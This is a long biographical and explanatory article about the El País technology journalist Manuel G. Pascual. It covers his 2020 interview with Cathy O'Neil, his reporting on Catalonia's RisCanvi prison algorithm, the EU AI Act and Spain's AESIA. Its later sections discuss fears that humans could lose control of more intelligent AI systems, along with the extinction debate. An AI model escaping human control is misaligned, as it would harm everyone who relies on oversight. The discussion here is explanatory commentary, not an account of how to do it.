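# Manuel G. Pascual: career and reporting on artificial intelligence at El País

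## Education, early posts and the move to El País's technology section

Manuel González Pascual, who signs as Manuel G. Pascual, is a Spanish journalist who covers technology for the daily newspaper El País. His subjects include the harm algorithms can do to the people they assess, the regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union and the dangers of more advanced systems. In 2020 he ran the newsroom of an El País magazine on digital transformation, the changes that companies, schools and public bodies go through as they move their work onto digital technology.

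The firmest date in Pascual's early career is June 2020, when the masthead of El País Retina's *¿Qué aspecto tendrá la escuela que viene?* (2020) ("What will the school to come look like?") listed him as *jefe de redacción*, or chief newsroom editor. The holder of that post runs the newsroom and reports to the director, then Bernardo Marín García. Pascual also sat on the eight-member editorial committee. The work address beside his name includes the surname González, which helps confirm his identity, since Pascual is a common name in Spain and the same issue quotes an entrepreneur called Cristian Pascual.

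The masthead lists his job title in a particular month, but it doesn't show where he studied, where he had worked before, when he took the job or when he moved to El País's technology section.

### El País Retina

The Retina brand included a magazine, a website and a programme of events. Ediciones El País, the newspaper's publishing company, published the magazine, whose legal-deposit number dates from 2017. The June 2020 issue was the twenty-eighth. The magazine had a small staff. Two people who edited copy and finalised the pages worked under Marín and Pascual, as did a picture editor. An art director handled the design, and Guillermo Vega headed the website.

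A separate team under Prisa, the media group that owns El País, ran the events. The team's director of content, Jaime García Cantero, also sat on the magazine's editorial committee. Pascual's name is not on the events list, so his magazine post doesn't justify crediting him with talks or panels that Retina organised.

Spain was still under pandemic restrictions when the staff put the issue together. The magazine's journalists had to request a safe-conduct to cross Madrid and interview Isabel Celaá, then education minister, and they kept their distance during the hour and a half they spent with her. The interview was central to a cover story on whether school closures would speed up the digitalisation of teaching. In his opening letter, Marín wrote that the closures had exposed digital inequalities closely tied to income. Some children had broadband, their own computer and adults with advanced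 digital skills around them. Others shared a computer with siblings and with parents working from home, and about 10% had no internet at all.

The rest of the El País Retina issue had articles on the Red Cross centre that coordinated its pandemic response, on driverless buses for the Timanfaya National Park, and on herders who used geolocation to manage their flocks. It also included a test of a Google wifi extender, an electric Citroën that needs no driving licence, and an actress's account of why she kept deleting Instagram. Artificial intelligence was one of many topics, and came up in a profile of a symptom-checking app, a humorous column on deepfakes (fabricated video that looks real) and, more critically, the pages on Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who doubted that apps could control the pandemic.

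This was a general magazine about life with technology, part consumer guide and part social reporting. The cover story was about who loses when an institution goes digital, and automated decisions raise a similar question, though one issue is too little to explain what Pascual wrote afterwards.

### What an automated decision system is

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people and so influences decisions about them. A typical system starts from records of past cases and looks for features associated with an outcome, such as an unpaid loan or a new offence. It then compares a new person with those patterns and assigns them a score or category. A bank clerk, judge or police officer may still make the final decision, but they may need a reason to depart from the system's result.

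The symptom checker in the June 2020 issue is a mild example. Patricia Coll Rubio's profile of Mediktor, the start-up behind it, describes a free app that uses artificial intelligence to estimate a user's risk of having covid-19 and the urgency of the case. The company's medical team kept the data up to date. Mediktor's chief executive, Cristian Pascual, presented the app as a step before seeing a doctor. It suggested a possible diagnosis, how urgent the case was and what kind of specialist to see. He said it replaced "Doctor Google", the unsafe habit of looking up symptoms online, rather than the clinician. A mistake could still hurt someone, for instance by persuading a sick person to stay at home, but users choose to consult the app and can ignore its advice.

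A defendant has much less freedom of that kind. Telos, the Telefónica foundation's magazine, gives the example of COMPAS, a program the United States justice system uses to predict whether offenders will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased and tended to predict a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. The defendant did not ask for the score, and someone else acts on it. Telos concludes that intelligent machines need audits to make sure they do not harm any person or group.

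The essay *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos* applies the term "algorithmic bias" to systems whose predictions systematically benefit one group of people over another, with unfair or unequal results. Every predictive system makes mistakes, so errors alone don't show bias. If, to take invented figures, a program wrongly marks 10 out of every 100 harmless people as dangerous, and the rate is the same in every group, the program may be unacceptably inaccurate, but this count gives no sign of bias. If the rate is 15 per 100 in one group and 5 per 100 in another of the same size, the average is still 10, which hides the fact that harmless people in the first group are three times as likely to be wrongly marked.

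This can happen without any programmer intending it, because past records reflect the habits of the institutions that made them. Arrest data, for example, depend on where the police patrolled as well as where people broke the law, and a program trained on the data picks up both patterns. A journalist reporting on such a system therefore has to find out what data went in, what the score meant to the people who used it, and who was harmed by its mistakes. The company or public body that runs the software holds much of that information, which is one reason reporters in this field rely so heavily on outside researchers and auditors.

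### The reporter's voice and the voices of his sources

That reliance on experts makes it harder to tell what a technology journalist himself thinks. Much of what he publishes is other people's opinion, and a striking sentence under his byline may be a quotation or paraphrase of a source.

In an interview, the minister, Celaá, told the magazine that in-person education is irreplaceable, and the cover carried the remark in quotation marks. By quoting her, the magazine claimed only that she had said it. In his letter, however, Marín made the same claim himself. He credited Celaá, then argued that classroom teaching does most for a pupil's intellectual and emotional development, and that after two months indoors parents and children needed a few hours' rest from each other.

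The interviewer or his editors chose the guest, and he chose the questions and wrote the introduction. These choices are decent evidence of what he finds important but poor evidence of what he believes, since a good interviewer will raise objections he does not share. Likewise, O'Neil's doubts about pandemic apps are her own, and the magazine's staff may not have shared them.

News reports and profiles mix the reporter's voice more closely with those of the sources. When Mariló García profiled Poween, a start-up with an energy-saving kit for the home, she put the promised savings of 10% to 30% inside a quotation from its founder and added "he says". The headline, "Maximise savings", dropped the attribution. It would mislead anyone trying to judge her opinion of the kit, and on many publications the reporter does not write the headline. Carlos Risco's short piece on an inflatable anti-virus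 bubble mostly describes the object, but in one passage he remarks, in his own voice, that an idea which would have sounded extravagant two months earlier no longer seemed entirely absurd. Unattributed remarks like this are the best evidence a report offers about its author, though they are usually mild and few.

Signed opinion is far stronger evidence, provided the reader catches the tone. In his column on deepfakes, Sergio C. Fanjul jokingly proposed that people might use fake video to answer calls while still in their pyjamas. He also warned seriously that realistic false videos are very dangerous in societies that rarely check what they see on social media, so anyone who noted only the proposal would get his position backwards.

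An editor's views are even harder to infer. As chief newsroom editor, Pascual presumably influenced what the magazine published, but the masthead does not show which articles he commissioned, rewrote or argued against. It also carries a disclaimer that the magazine does not necessarily share its contributors' opinions. His job in June 2020 is good evidence of the subjects he worked with every month, but not that he shared the views of everyone who wrote about them.

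## Reporting on algorithmic harms, from 2020

The June 2020 issue includes Pascual's four-page interview with Cathy O'Neil, the American mathematician whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes how algorithms harm the poor. O'Neil earned a doctorate at Harvard, spent four years in finance, joined the Occupy Wall Street movement and later founded Orcaa, a consultancy that audits algorithms. Pascual spoke to her by video call while New York was under lockdown.

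Pascual opened his introduction in El País Retina by saying, without attribution, that using an algorithm to pick the best candidate for a job or decide on a loan isn't impartial or technically perfect, and doesn't prevent discrimination. He thought this was obvious by 2020, though handing difficult decisions to software had seemed a good idea a few years earlier. He credited the change to the many cases of bias that had come to light and to O'Neil's book.

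The next passage summarises O'Neil's book, and there it is harder to tell his views from hers. He quotes her description of algorithms as "opinions locked in mathematics". Then, without quotation marks, he writes that algorithms are not sexist, racist or classist, but that their developers' decisions can make the results so, and that the least well-off suffer most. It is reasonable to think he shared this view, since he didn't attribute it to O'Neil.

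Pascual's sentence is incomplete as an explanation, because past records can bias a program whatever its developers intend. It also leaves out the officials who act on a score, and these officials became central to his reporting a year later.

### Why O'Neil expected contact-tracing apps to fail

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to log which other phones have been nearby. When a user tests positive for the virus, the app can warn the owners of those phones. Pascual wrote that the apparent success of such apps in some Asian countries had prompted other countries, including Spain and the United States, to look for a version that met Western privacy standards.

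O'Neil's first objection to the apps was that they would miss several groups of people. Prisoners, the elderly and the homeless often have no smartphone. Others have a phone but good reasons not to take part: irregular immigrants fear deportation, and some workers can't afford to stay at home. Still others have a phone and papers but no health insurance to pay for treatment. She argued that these groups coincide almost perfectly with the people at greatest risk of infection, so an app that misses them can't trace the epidemic.

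Simple arithmetic partly supports her. The app registers an encounter only if both people use it. If 60% of a population used it and everyone mixed at random, it would register only 36% of encounters (0.6 × 0.6). It would register an even smaller share of dangerous encounters if infections were more common among the 40% without the app.

Pascual asked whether the app would work if everyone had a smartphone and a connection. O'Neil replied that a voluntary app would have the same problem, because many of those most at risk would choose not to use it. She said a compulsory one, like China's social credit surveillance system, would work better but would oppress people.

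He then asked whether contact tracing could respect privacy. O'Neil thought people usually conflated private apps with optional ones, which rely on users going into quarantine even when it is against their interests. She found it hard to imagine an app that was both compulsory and private. "You don't have much faith in people," Pascual remarked. She answered that quarantine is useless if only part of the population cooperates, and that in the United States half the public would see it as an attack on their freedom while the other half would have to keep working. She said she did not know about Europe.

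That reservation matters because her argument depends heavily on American conditions. Fear of medical bills matters much less in a country with a public health service, such as Spain. Her claim about quarantine is also too strong. One infected person who stays at home may avoid infecting several others, whatever the rest of the population does, and some of those others may have no phone. Her argument gives good reason to expect that an app would protect some groups less than others, but it can't establish that the total benefit would be negligible. The total depends on how many people install the app, how quickly it warns them and what they do next.

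O'Neil was more persuasive on what should accompany the technology. By her account, Singapore's president had said on television that the key to containing the virus there was interviewing people who had tested positive and then looking for their contacts, not the app. She added that paid sick leave and free tests and treatment had helped too. These measures address the reasons she had given for people not taking part.

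### Weapons of math destruction and surveillance

In a box beside the interview, Pascual gave the definition from O'Neil's book, in which a weapon of math destruction is an algorithm that is opaque, harms all or part of the population, and operates on a large scale. Scale matters because a prejudiced bank manager can turn people away from only one branch, while a faulty program that every bank uses can shut the same person out everywhere. An algorithm must meet all three conditions, so a contact-tracing app with published code might not qualify, however badly it worked.

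Pascual asked O'Neil what she would change if she were writing the book again, and she said she would add a chapter on children's data, which she had not been able to investigate in 2015. Google, Facebook and Amazon had education projects that collected huge amounts of information about how children learn. She said she had no proof that they had done anything illegal, but she suspected that the field was full of weapons of math destruction. The pandemic's shift to life online could begin a golden age for data collectors, especially those who wanted data on children. The interview appeared in an issue whose cover story was about digital schooling.

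When Pascual asked whether she could imagine something like social credit in Europe or the United States, she replied that it already existed but people didn't admit it. She said China had been open about building a tool for social control. She argued that in the United States the system could act only against people without power, by which she meant black people and the poor, while marketing made it look attractive to everyone else. She said it tracked people, predicted what they would do and stopped them from doing things.

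Pascual objected that private companies carry out this surveillance in the United States for commercial ends, whereas in China the government centralises it. O'Neil partly agreed, but said that many companies do the work in China too, though the government then controls them. She thought the main difference was that Western governments don't say they are watching, but let companies collect the data and then benefit from it. She said that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence service, had access to the profiles that the data broker Acxiom holds on anyone in the country who spends money. She thought privacy law offered little protection because it covers only narrow categories such as medical records, while a person's shopping can reveal diabetes or cancer.

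The claim about the agency is the most serious factual allegation in the interview, and the magazine repeated it in large type. O'Neil gave no evidence for it in the interview, and Pascual didn't ask for any. He was better at testing her reasoning than her facts. When he asked about companies and the state, she made a distinction that her first answer had blurred, but he didn't ask her to respond to an epidemiologist's case for the apps.

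He ended by asking whether a coronavirus app would become part of this surveillance. "Exactly," she said, explaining that Facebook activity can reveal which party someone supports but not whether they have the virus, so the app would create a new database. This is in slight tension with her first argument. People the app can't detect miss its warnings but also stay out of its database, so the two harms fall on different people.

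### RisCanvi, the Catalan prison algorithm

Pascual's *RisCanvi*, which El País published on 11 July 2021, is about software that Catalonia's prison service has used since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates pose. When a prisoner applies for parole or for the more open regime known as third grade, a judge receives a report from the prison's professional staff, and the algorithm produces part of it. Pascual remarked that few people knew a machine was making such a sensitive assessment.

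Every new inmate goes through a short version with ten items, including any history of violence, age at first offence, drug or alcohol problems and family support. It rates the inmate as low or high risk, and a high rating leads to the full version, which has 43 items and requires a structured interview. Those items include schooling, impulsiveness, IQ and the criminal history of the people around the prisoner, and the full version rates risk as low, medium or high. The weight of each item varies with sex, age and nationality. Staff update the data every six months, and the software estimates five risks: reoffending in general, violent reoffending, violence inside prison, self-harm and failure to return from leave.

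Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist whose University of Barcelona group developed RisCanvi, told Pascual that it used basic multiple regression and no artificial intelligence. Multiple regression estimates how much weight to give each item when predicting an outcome, in this case using a database of 800 cases.

Jordi Camps, a senior official in the prison service, said the service had wanted better forecasts, above all for low-risk prisoners who sometimes never got out on leave. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), Martínez Garay's team of legal scholars and statisticians gave a harsher history, tracing the tool to a commission that the Catalan government set up in 2007 amid public alarm over the release of people convicted of serious crimes. Both accounts could be true, but a tool that officials commission out of fear of releasing the wrong person may be used differently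 from one meant to let more people out.

#### How well it predicts

Pascual judged the effectiveness of RisCanvi "not bad" on the available data. He relied partly on Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University who had obtained access to the algorithm and put its AUC at 0.7. AUC is the chance that the software will give a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. People who worked from the same 43 items did about as well. Castillo thought RisCanvi's strength lay more in its choice of items than in the calculation.

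The other evidence was a 2014 study by a Catalan government research centre, whose results Pascual called conclusive. He reported that 77% of prisoners with a medium or high rating reoffended within four years of release, while 57% of those who did not reoffend had received a low rating. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same prisoners. Of every 100 people who did not reoffend, 43 must have had a medium or high rating. If those 43 were only 23% of everyone with such a rating, about 144 others must have reoffended, and the reoffending rate for the whole group would be at least 59%. Perhaps 77% was really the share of reoffenders whom the software had flagged, which would be much less useful to a judge assessing an individual prisoner. Either way, 43% of those who did not reoffend had received a medium or high rating, so it was generous to call the results conclusive.

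The Catalan government later commissioned an audit from Dribia, a data company. *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) gives AUC scores close to Castillo's and also breaks down the errors. The table shows Dribia's results for the full version. Only a high rating counts as a warning in the table, so a prisoner rated medium who later reoffends counts as a miss.

| Risk | AUC | Rated high, but the event did not happen | Event happened, but not rated high |
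|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 12% | 51% |
| Violence inside prison | 0.75 | 21% | 44% |
| Breach of sentence | 0.64 | 24% | 56% |
| Reoffending in general | 0.65 | 6% | 81% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 10% | 72% |

The third column is the share of all prisoners without an incident who received a high rating, and the fourth is the share of all prisoners with an incident who did not receive one. On the short version, the miss rate for breach of sentence was 100%. However, the auditors considered only the algorithm's output, and a prisoner who scores high on any one risk in the short version then gets the full assessment for all five.

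Dribia concluded that the thresholds favour few false alarms but lead to many misses. Martínez Garay's team, which analysed only violent reoffending, reported a large number of false alarms. Both can be right, because violent reoffending is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend violently, in line with the auditors' rate of about 5% for the incidents they studied. The full version would rate about 14 of those 50 as high risk, along with about 94 (10%) of the other 950. Only 13% of the 108 prisoners rated high risk would reoffend violently. A low rating is much more reliable, since most prisoners don't reoffend violently.

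#### Bias

Camps defended the tool to Pascual as a check on staff prejudice. Sex offenders often behave very well in prison, which could mislead an official, and some officials might be hard on Roma prisoners or drug users. Castillo had found no evidence of major discrimination but wanted much closer scrutiny, because criminal justice data are among the most biased.

The later evaluations support some of Camps's defence. Dribia detected no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, although errors were somewhat more common for prisoners under 30. The short version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and the under-30s, and made more errors in predicting whether foreigners would reoffend. Martínez Garay's team found that the algorithm was no harsher on foreigners when assessing violent reoffending, but that it was extraordinarily severe on prisoners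 with addictions or mental health problems and on the very poor. Camps had expected it to protect drug users, among other groups.

Pascual wrote in 2021 that no other Spanish region had a system like it. That was wrong, though few people could have corrected him then. Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024), in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR*, revealed the workings of another algorithm, which Spanish prisons had used for about thirty years, mainly in decisions on leave. Until then, outsiders had known only which factors went into it. According to García's *Las prisiones españolas usan un algoritmo sin actualizar desde 1993*, it rates foreigners from outside the European Union who have no ties to Spain as maximum risk, and more than 200 rulings cited it in 2024.

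#### What people do with the score

Pascual's article is best on the people who use RisCanvi. Staff can change a rating they disagree with, but Camps said they did so in only 1% of cases. Gemma Galdón, the head of Eticas Consulting, which was planning an outside audit of RisCanvi, called this discretion a very serious problem. She said that without clear instructions, some users will trust the software and simply approve its result. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms, also worried that officials would hide behind a score when it suited them and reject it when it clashed with their prejudices.

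A similar pattern appears in VioGén, which Pascual did not mention in the article. This police system estimates the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Galdón's organisation, Eticas, began studying it in 2017 and dedicated *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) to O'Neil. According to Eticas' summary of that work, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. That could mean either that the scores are usually right or that officers don't examine them.

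Errors have different consequences in the two systems. Martínez Garay's team accepted VioGén's many false alarms because police protection for a woman who turns out not to need it barely restricts the rights of the man she reported. They were more concerned by signs, in very incomplete data, that the system protected women born abroad less well. Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that in December 2026, after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, the interior ministry was preparing a new risk protocol that the next government would have to introduce.

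A false alarm in RisCanvi can keep someone in prison. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told Pascual that a high score didn't necessarily rule out release and might lead instead to a shorter leave or an electronic tag. But the criminologist Varona (2024) wrote in *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal* that a medium or high rating was normally enough for prosecutors to contest any leave. Varona added that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers received no detailed information about the tool when it came into use. Martínez Garay's team found that in some courts the appeal itself suspends the leave for months, so a prisoner may finish the sentence before winning the case.

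Low scores carry less weight. A Catalan study cited by the same team found that a third of convicted prisoners with a low rating never received an ordinary leave. Their reoffending rate was 31.2%, against 10.3% for those who did. Staff may have refused leave to the people who worried them most, so the gap doesn't prove that leave prevents crime. But the study casts doubt on Camps's 1% figure, because staff who leave a low rating unchanged on the form can still ignore it when they decide.

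#### The government's response

Camps admitted to Pascual that RisCanvi had plenty of room for improvement, and expected it to move towards machine learning. In 2024 the Catalan government published Dribia's audit and descriptions of the risk factors. It also posts anonymised data that outside researchers can analyse, but it did not let Martínez Garay's team interview prison staff. The team still judged RisCanvi by far the most transparent of the three Spanish systems it examined. The others were VioGén and VeriPol, a police program for detecting false robbery reports. According to the 2025 edition of the team's evaluation, all the RisCanvi formulas were still secret except the one for violent reoffending, which Castillo and a colleague had published.

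By O'Neil's test, RisCanvi is still partly opaque, covers a whole prison system, and can deprive people of their liberty through false alarms. Pascual did not apply her label to it, and the case for doing so has weakened because the system has become more open since he wrote.

The auditors also found that the software had no documentation, a problem his article had not mentioned. Any query or change therefore depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. Dribia recommended publishing the code, reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months, and replacing the formulas with a machine-learning model. With the same level of false alarms, the new model would correctly rate as high risk 10 to 20 more of every 100 prisoners who go on to reoffend or cause an incident. It could also bring RisCanvi under the EU AI Act. Martínez Garay reads the Act's definition of artificial intelligence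 as excluding the existing formulas because they do not learn.

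## Reporting on AI regulation and the dangers of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

RisCanvi calculates risk with fixed regression formulas, and its critics worry mostly about the officials who rely on them. In 2023 a different fear became prominent, which was that people might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton did much to spread it. His work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of their internal connections, underlies today's AI. El País interviewed him by video call days after he announced that he was leaving Google. It is unclear whether Pascual conducted the interview, but it covers fears that he later set against sceptics' arguments.

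### Hinton and the proposed pause

Hinton, then 75, gave his age as one reason for leaving. According to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also left because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. In interviews that month he pointed out that thousands of copies of one model can each study something different and then share the numbers that store what they have learned, while people have to teach each other slowly, in words. A system that learns this way could know far more than any person, and nobody had shown how to control something more intelligent than its makers.

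In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Hinton told El País that the letter was "completely naive", according to Mammoth Times' *Hinton issues another AI warning*. The best he could recommend was that many very intelligent people work out how to contain the dangers. He also called AI a fantastic technology, citing medicine, new materials and earthquake and flood forecasting.

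He had a point about the pause, because a laboratory that stops loses ground to any that carries on. The letter called for governments to step in if the companies refused, but governments compete with each other too. His alternative also has a weakness, since research on control takes time, which the pause was meant to provide.

El País's Spanish headline on 7 May 2023 was gloomier than the English one five days later. In the Spanish headline, Hinton said that if there was any way to control artificial intelligence, we had to discover it before it was too late. The English headline said that we needed to find a way, omitting his doubt that one exists.

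Geoffrey Hinton's position has since moved towards international institutions. In April 2025 Fortune reported that he compared AI to a tiger cub and thought a system with humanlike cognitive abilities could arrive within ten years. By October 2026 he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). Days later he told El País that he was "not a doomer" and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 1%, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). That figure is consistent with his call for containment, because with more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying is equivalent, on average, to more than 80 million deaths.

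### The arguments against an AI apocalypse

On 15 September 2026, five weeks before that interview with Hinton, Pascual published *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?* (Pascual, 2026), in which he contrasted the fear of human extinction with the arguments of experts who reject it. He opened with claims from the previous few days that humanity might die out, that AI might be uncontrollable, and that the industry, rather than regulators, should rein in its own progress.

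On Tuesday of the previous week, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The same day, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned because he didn't want his work to contribute to human extinction. He said AI could kill us before 2030. That Friday, Anthropic announced that it had halted possible attempts to develop chemical weapons with its models.

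These events support different worries. The proof is evidence of what the models can do. The resignation shows that one well-placed person was frightened, though not that he was right, and the date he gave is much more specific than Hinton's 1% figure. The chemical weapons case is about people misusing a model, which could kill many people even if the model only followed instructions.

Pascual then reported two claims by the sceptics. The first is that people exaggerate what these systems can do. The mathematical result is strong evidence against this, since mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for decades. OpenAI announced it amid accusations of plagiarism, and in another El País headline that week, two Spanish mathematicians said that AI wouldn't have solved the problem without their idea. If they are right, they deserve some of the credit, but the model still finished a proof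 that nobody else had. A sceptic could still reply that skill at mathematics, where a proof can be checked, is weak evidence of an ability to take over the world.

The second claim is that the industry uses old fears to distract from harm it is already doing. The article's examples include mental health problems among some users, disruption to education and work, pollution from data centres and their use of water and energy, and autonomous weapons that are already killing people in several war zones. The standfirst adds that, according to some experts, there is no scientific evidence that AI could cause extinction, and that saying otherwise can serve "very specific interests".

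Those interests might include impressing investors, who hear that a product is powerful when a company says it could end the world, and drawing attention away from this year's electricity bill with a debate about 2030. But this explains the behaviour of companies better than that of the people who leave them. The engineer gave up his job, and Hinton, by Fortune's account, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. More importantly, a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

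The point about evidence is stronger, but it has limits. Nobody can report on human extinction after it happens, so the evidence has to come indirectly from what the models can do, how they behave in tests, and whether their makers can stop them. That evidence may be too weak to justify a date like 2030, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero, and even a small risk of so large a loss may be worth the effort of reducing.

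The only judgement Pascual made in his own voice in the opening was that the systems were already very powerful and that, given their rate of growth, "no one knows how far they could go". He attributed the charge of exaggeration to other experts, then asked whether we are all going to die or there is nothing to fear. The question is a good hook, but it leaves out the possibility that the sceptics are right about the present harms and Hinton about the future ones.

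### What the EU AI Act covers

European law also covers both sets of worries. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, according to *Reglamento IA de la Unión Europea* (2024), a guide by the law firm CMS. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and several uses Pascual had written about or discussed with O'Neil fall in its two strictest tiers.

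| Tier | What the Act requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment; predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them |
| High risk | Risk management, checks on the data, documentation, records of use and human oversight | Choosing job candidates; deciding who is creditworthy; estimating the risk that someone will reoffend |
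| Transparency | People must know that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | Chatbots; deepfakes |
| Minimal | No specific duties | Spam filters |

Pascual introduced O'Neil in 2020 with two examples, job applications and loans. The rules on human oversight also address the problem he had found in Catalan prisons, where officials could change a score but almost never did. People who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Whether the rules change anything will depend on how much time and authority these supervisors have.

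The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Examples in the Act's preamble include help with chemical weapons and loss of human control. Similar fears were in the news when Pascual wrote in September 2026.

The law covers the sceptics' list unevenly. It bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, and it classifies software that marks exams or screens job applicants as high risk, but it has no provisions for workers whose jobs disappear. Developers of general-purpose models have to document energy consumption but not limit it. Autonomous weapons, the deadliest item on the list, fall outside the Act when they are used exclusively for military purposes.

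The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Union had therefore just put off some of its main protections against present harms when Pascual reported the complaint that talk of extinction was hiding them. The delay isn't good evidence for that complaint, because the Commission had justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards that companies could follow, not by any need to deal with extinction first.

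### AESIA, the Spanish supervisor

Member states do much of the Act's enforcement. Spain's government approved the statute of a dedicated body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), in August 2023, almost a year before the Act came into force (BOE, *Real Decreto 729/2023*). AESIA's *Información Institucional* lists the agency's tasks as supervision, advice, raising awareness and training, with the aim of reducing risks to safety, privacy, health, equal treatment and fundamental rights.

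AESIA, a state agency, answers to the ministry for digital transformation. Its position is awkward because public bodies run some of the systems most likely to affect people's rights, and the same ministry wants Spanish companies to adopt AI. The title of MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026) quotes AESIA's director as saying that Spain "is designing AI governance in Europe". Spain moved early, but the rules AESIA applies are mostly European.

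In March 2025, the government presented its own bill on the good use and governance of AI. Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*, writes that it looks like a copy of the European regulation in the form of a national law. Since an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, repeating it adds little, but a national law can usefully settle which authority supervises which systems and what the penalties are.

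In April 2026 the digital minister, Óscar López, launched an Ideas Laboratory at AESIA and said Spain wanted to be among the leaders in regulating AI. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), about thirty experts will advise it on AI's effects on women, children, disinformation and work. These topics are much closer to the sceptics' concerns than to Hinton's.
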